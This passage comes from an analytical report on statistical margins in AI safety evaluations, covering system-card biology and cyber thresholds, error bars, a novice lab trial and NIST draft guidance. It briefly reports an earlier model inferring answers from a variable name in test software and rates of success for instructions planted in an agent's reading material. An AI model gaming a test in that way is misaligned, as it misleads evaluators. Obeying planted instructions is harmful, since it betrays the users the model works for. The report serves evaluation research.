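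Sampling error hardly matters to this decision, because the attacks in the expert-led tests either worked or didn't. The doubt is about whether the hardened targets OpenAI describes are enough to establish the "many" in its definition. The framework doesn't say what number counts as "many", so nobody can compute a margin. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable as a precaution, but it depends on a judgement that a model that broke these systems would also break similar ones.

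### Biology scores in the GPT-6 Astra system card

The biology section of the same system card has numerical thresholds. For the High level, OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and takes its thresholds from the performance of human experts. It compares a single score with each threshold, without subtracting sampling error from it.

Astra refuses to answer some questions, so its score may understate its knowledge. OpenAI adjusts for this by reporting a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This second score is a worst-case bound in the sense used throughout this report, and it is the right figure for ruling a capability out, while the unadjusted score is the right one for ruling it in. The table adds one-sided 95% limits, calculated from the number of questions using the normal approximation.

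| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score (lower limit) | Refusals counted as correct (upper limit) | Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 322 | 31% | 55.8% (51.2%) | 63.1% (67.5%) | Ruled in |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% (33.6%) | 45.4% (53.3%) | Ruled out |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% (53.1%) | 90.0% (96.4%) | Neither |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% (41.9%) | 63.5% (69.8%) | Ruled in |

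OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. On one of these, the tacit-knowledge test, Astra is above the threshold only if it would have correctly answered at least 11 of the 16 questions it refused. The test therefore leaves open whether Astra crossed the threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High either way.

The 156 questions about unpublished protocols include three for each protocol. Even if those three always had the same result, the lower limit would still be 0.6 points above the threshold. The result for published protocols is much more fragile. Its upper limit is less than a point below the threshold, and the threshold is itself an estimate, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores. The 95% interval for that percentile runs from the 12th lowest of the 19 scores to the highest, by the sorting method that Kielhöfer and colleagues use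 for robustness. For the unpublished protocols, OpenAI had only 12 experts, and there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile. If the threshold is supposed to mean "as good as a strong expert", the margin should also include the error in estimating it.

OpenAI has four tests of biological design for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It came closest when predicting how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, and the threshold is 0.600. A standard approximation for rank correlations puts the upper limit at about 0.565, which reduces the margin from 0.072 to roughly 0.035. This limit accounts for the choice of variants but not for variation between runs of the model.

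To limit the effect of refusals on the newer tests, OpenAI also ran a version of Astra trained to help with every request. This version scored lower than the ordinary model on one test (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better on two others. OpenAI reports the better result, which is cautious when the aim is to rule out a capability.

One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows that a score far below a threshold can mean very little. Astra had to pick which one of five proteins binds to a target, and it scored 0% against a threshold of 30%. Random guessing would average 20%, so the 0% probably reflects how the model approached the task more than what it knows. OpenAI also found that earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable name in the test software that only one protein was correct. An interval around the score would not have revealed either problem.

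The self-improvement tests leave a smaller margin. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05%), which OpenAI places below its threshold for High capability. The exact binomial upper limit is 88%, so the result rules out Astra having crossed the threshold only if the threshold is above 88%.

### Intervals and robustness checks in system cards

The Astra card gives 95% intervals for one important set of results, the share of adversarial prompts that the model refuses. OpenAI doesn't explain next to the table how it computed them or what it resampled. As a robustness check, it took half of the prompts from an attacker program whose prompts it kept out of the training data. In another test, attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts. The security company Gray Swan similarly estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts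 to plant instructions in an agent's reading material would work. The rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These demanding tests cover persistent attackers, whom a single-attempt test misses. But OpenAI presents the results as improvements over earlier models and doesn't compare them with a minimum acceptable rate, so there is no margin from which to subtract an error.

The table of misbehaviour in simulated offices lists a rate of 0.0% for destructive actions by Astra but omits the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the rate. OpenAI does warn in the same chapter that zero observed failures don't establish reliability elsewhere.

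One external result in the card has a named method. UK AISI estimated that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, can solve maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and the chart shows a 95% bootstrap interval. Other analysts estimated 15 to 40 minutes from different benchmarks. UK AISI warns that its estimate may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training, and the bootstrap interval doesn't account for that error.

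Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 depends more on judgement. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not with new ones (CB-2). The executive summary justifies the CB-2 judgement on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still has several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. The weaknesses are evidence against CB-2 because they are reasons why the model couldn't replace an expert. The comparison on its own would be risky, because a series of modest improvements could cross the threshold without any single comparison showing it.

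For AI research and development, the summary states that Anthropic's internal measures "do not show" that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic hasn't established a doubling. To rule one out, Anthropic would need an upper limit below 2 on the speed-up. A best estimate of 1.5 with an interval from 1.0 to 2.3, for example, would be consistent with the summary's statement but would not exclude a doubling.

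Anthropic adds that external testing by METR (2026) was consistent with its conclusion. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR calls its evaluation preliminary and says it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR's agreement therefore gives some support to Anthropic's judgement, but it isn't an independent check of a margin.

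The executive summary mentions a margin of error for election integrity, where the score was slightly lower than the previous model's, but not in its account of the weapons and research thresholds. Its "wider safety margin" against jailbreaks refers to safeguards that Anthropic has set to block more requests, which also causes more false alarms.

### Error bars that readers can't interpret

Error bars have become more common in developers' charts, but many of them are hard to use. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors, for error bars*, complains that most show one standard error in each direction, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to treat it as near certain. He found one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, METR's time-horizon page. (The jailbreak table in the Astra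 card is another exception.)

The choice between showing one standard error and a 95% confidence limit can reverse a threshold decision. Suppose 43 of the 500 prompts in the running example get a harmful answer, a rate of 8.6%. An error bar of one standard error ends at 9.9%, just below the 10% threshold, so the model looks safe on the chart. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 10.7%, which is above the threshold.

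Comparisons between two models are just as easy to misread. If two bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, so a gap between the bars isn't enough to establish a difference. If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, as Arawjo points out, so the models may still differ when their intervals overlap.

Arawjo objects that Anthropic's label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" leaves unclear whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. He doesn't discuss the words "within problems", which matter at least as much. They suggest that the bootstrap redraws the model's attempts at each problem and keeps the problems fixed. In that case the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, and the hypothetical model that always complies with the same 30 prompts would get an error bar of zero.

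Arawjo also writes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the count more exactly: Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from major conferences between 2018 and 2024 and examined 445 that presented benchmarks, of which about 71 (16%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the 16% describes academic practice up to 2024 and can't be applied to the system cards of 2026.

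### Three completions in ten, then six

UK AISI tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into and take over from start to finish. One checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

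The exact binomial 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. They overlap widely, but as with Arawjo's error bars, overlap alone doesn't show whether the checkpoints' success rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. Given nine successes in total, chance alone would divide them between two groups of ten at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 in 37% of cases.

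With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the test was very unlikely to find a statistically significant difference. If the later checkpoint had succeeded 8 times, the p-value would still have been 0.07, and only 9 or more successes would have brought it below 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, UK AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts per checkpoint.

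These results don't show that the rate stayed the same. If all success rates are treated as equally likely at the start, the probability that the later checkpoint is better is about 90%. That is a good reason to prepare for a more capable model, but it falls short of the usual standard for claiming that the rate rose.

The same runs do show that a model can complete the range, since one success is enough to establish that. They also put limits on how often it succeeds. The one-sided lower limit on the success rate is 8.7% for the earlier checkpoint and 30% for the later one. If a government set a threshold at a 25% success rate, the later checkpoint would be above it. The runs would not settle whether the earlier checkpoint had crossed it, because 25% lies between that checkpoint's lower limit and its upper limit of 61%.

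All twenty attempts were on one network, so resampling by network leaves a sample of one. More attempts on that network wouldn't show whether the result holds on others.

### A trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Most biology evaluations test a model's answers to questions, but a randomised trial published in February 2026 tested people. It assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. On the primary endpoint, which the researchers had chosen in advance, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

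With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is not evidence that AI makes novices worse, or even that it doesn't help them. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have needed about 320 people in each group.

In a post-hoc analysis, the researchers also estimated that success with AI was 1.4 times success without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer's threshold were a doubling of novices' success, the trial wouldn't rule out an effect that large, because the interval includes 2. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI helped at all. A tripling is outside the interval, but excluding it is less secure than it looks because the researchers chose the analysis after the data were in.

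The clearest finding is that most novices could not finish the work under the trial's conditions, even with these models. Four of 77 succeeded, which gives an exact upper limit of about 11.5% on the success rate.

The models in the trial were from mid-2025, however, and their age affects the two burdens of proof differently. If the trial had shown a large benefit, that finding would probably still hold for newer models, which are mostly more capable. An upper limit on the benefit applies only to the models tested and becomes outdated as better ones appear. How quickly this happens is hard to say. The non-profit SecureBio measured its highest scores so far on two virology tests with Astra, but on two other biology tests Astra scored level with GPT-5.6 Sol or below it. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with models from 2026. OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies might change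 its decision to treat Astra as High, which is sensible, since such studies measure directly what the question tests measure only by proxy.

### NIST's draft guidance and the case against a single number

Public guidance on these matters is recent. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft has three parts:

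1. Define the objective of the evaluation and select benchmarks that meet it.
2. Implement the evaluation and run it.
3. Analyse the results and report them.

The mixed models of NIST AI 800-3 would fit into the draft's third part. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do, though according to the draft many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. It covers only automated benchmarks, and the Center expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In the Astra decision, an evaluator could have used the draft for ExploitBench but not for the experts' attacks on the browser and the operating system, which were more direct evidence.

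Those attacks are also a good reason not to decide by a single numerical margin. A browser exploit after 41 hours, 86 solved challenges out of 226 and a failure on every fully hardened target share no scale on which they can be added up. Even the four Critical biology tests use four different measures: a rank correlation, a share of explained variance, a composite score and a log-likelihood on which lower is better. An evaluator could divide each distance by its standard error to get a common unit, but the result would reflect how precisely each test measured the model, not how much danger remains.

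The thresholds have the same weakness. OpenAI says three of its four Critical biology thresholds are difficult to set. It bases them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. A margin of 0.035 is exact only relative to a threshold that the experts could have set differently. Some of the most useful findings came from reading what the model did, such as the discovery that a variable name gave away an answer. An expert who sees this can lower their confidence in the test, while a formula can account for it only if someone anticipated the problem.

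When a decision rests on judgement, outsiders can't check which errors it accounts for. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card of Opus 5.5's predecessor, thezvi objects that the autonomy tests are fully saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them, and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That is unkind, but saturated tests can't rule out a capability, so the decision has to depend on something else.

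In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after several disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Greater uncertainty should lead to a more cautious rating, as it did here. But neither rating has a number attached, so readers can't tell how much the uncertainty grew or how much more would have changed the decision to release.
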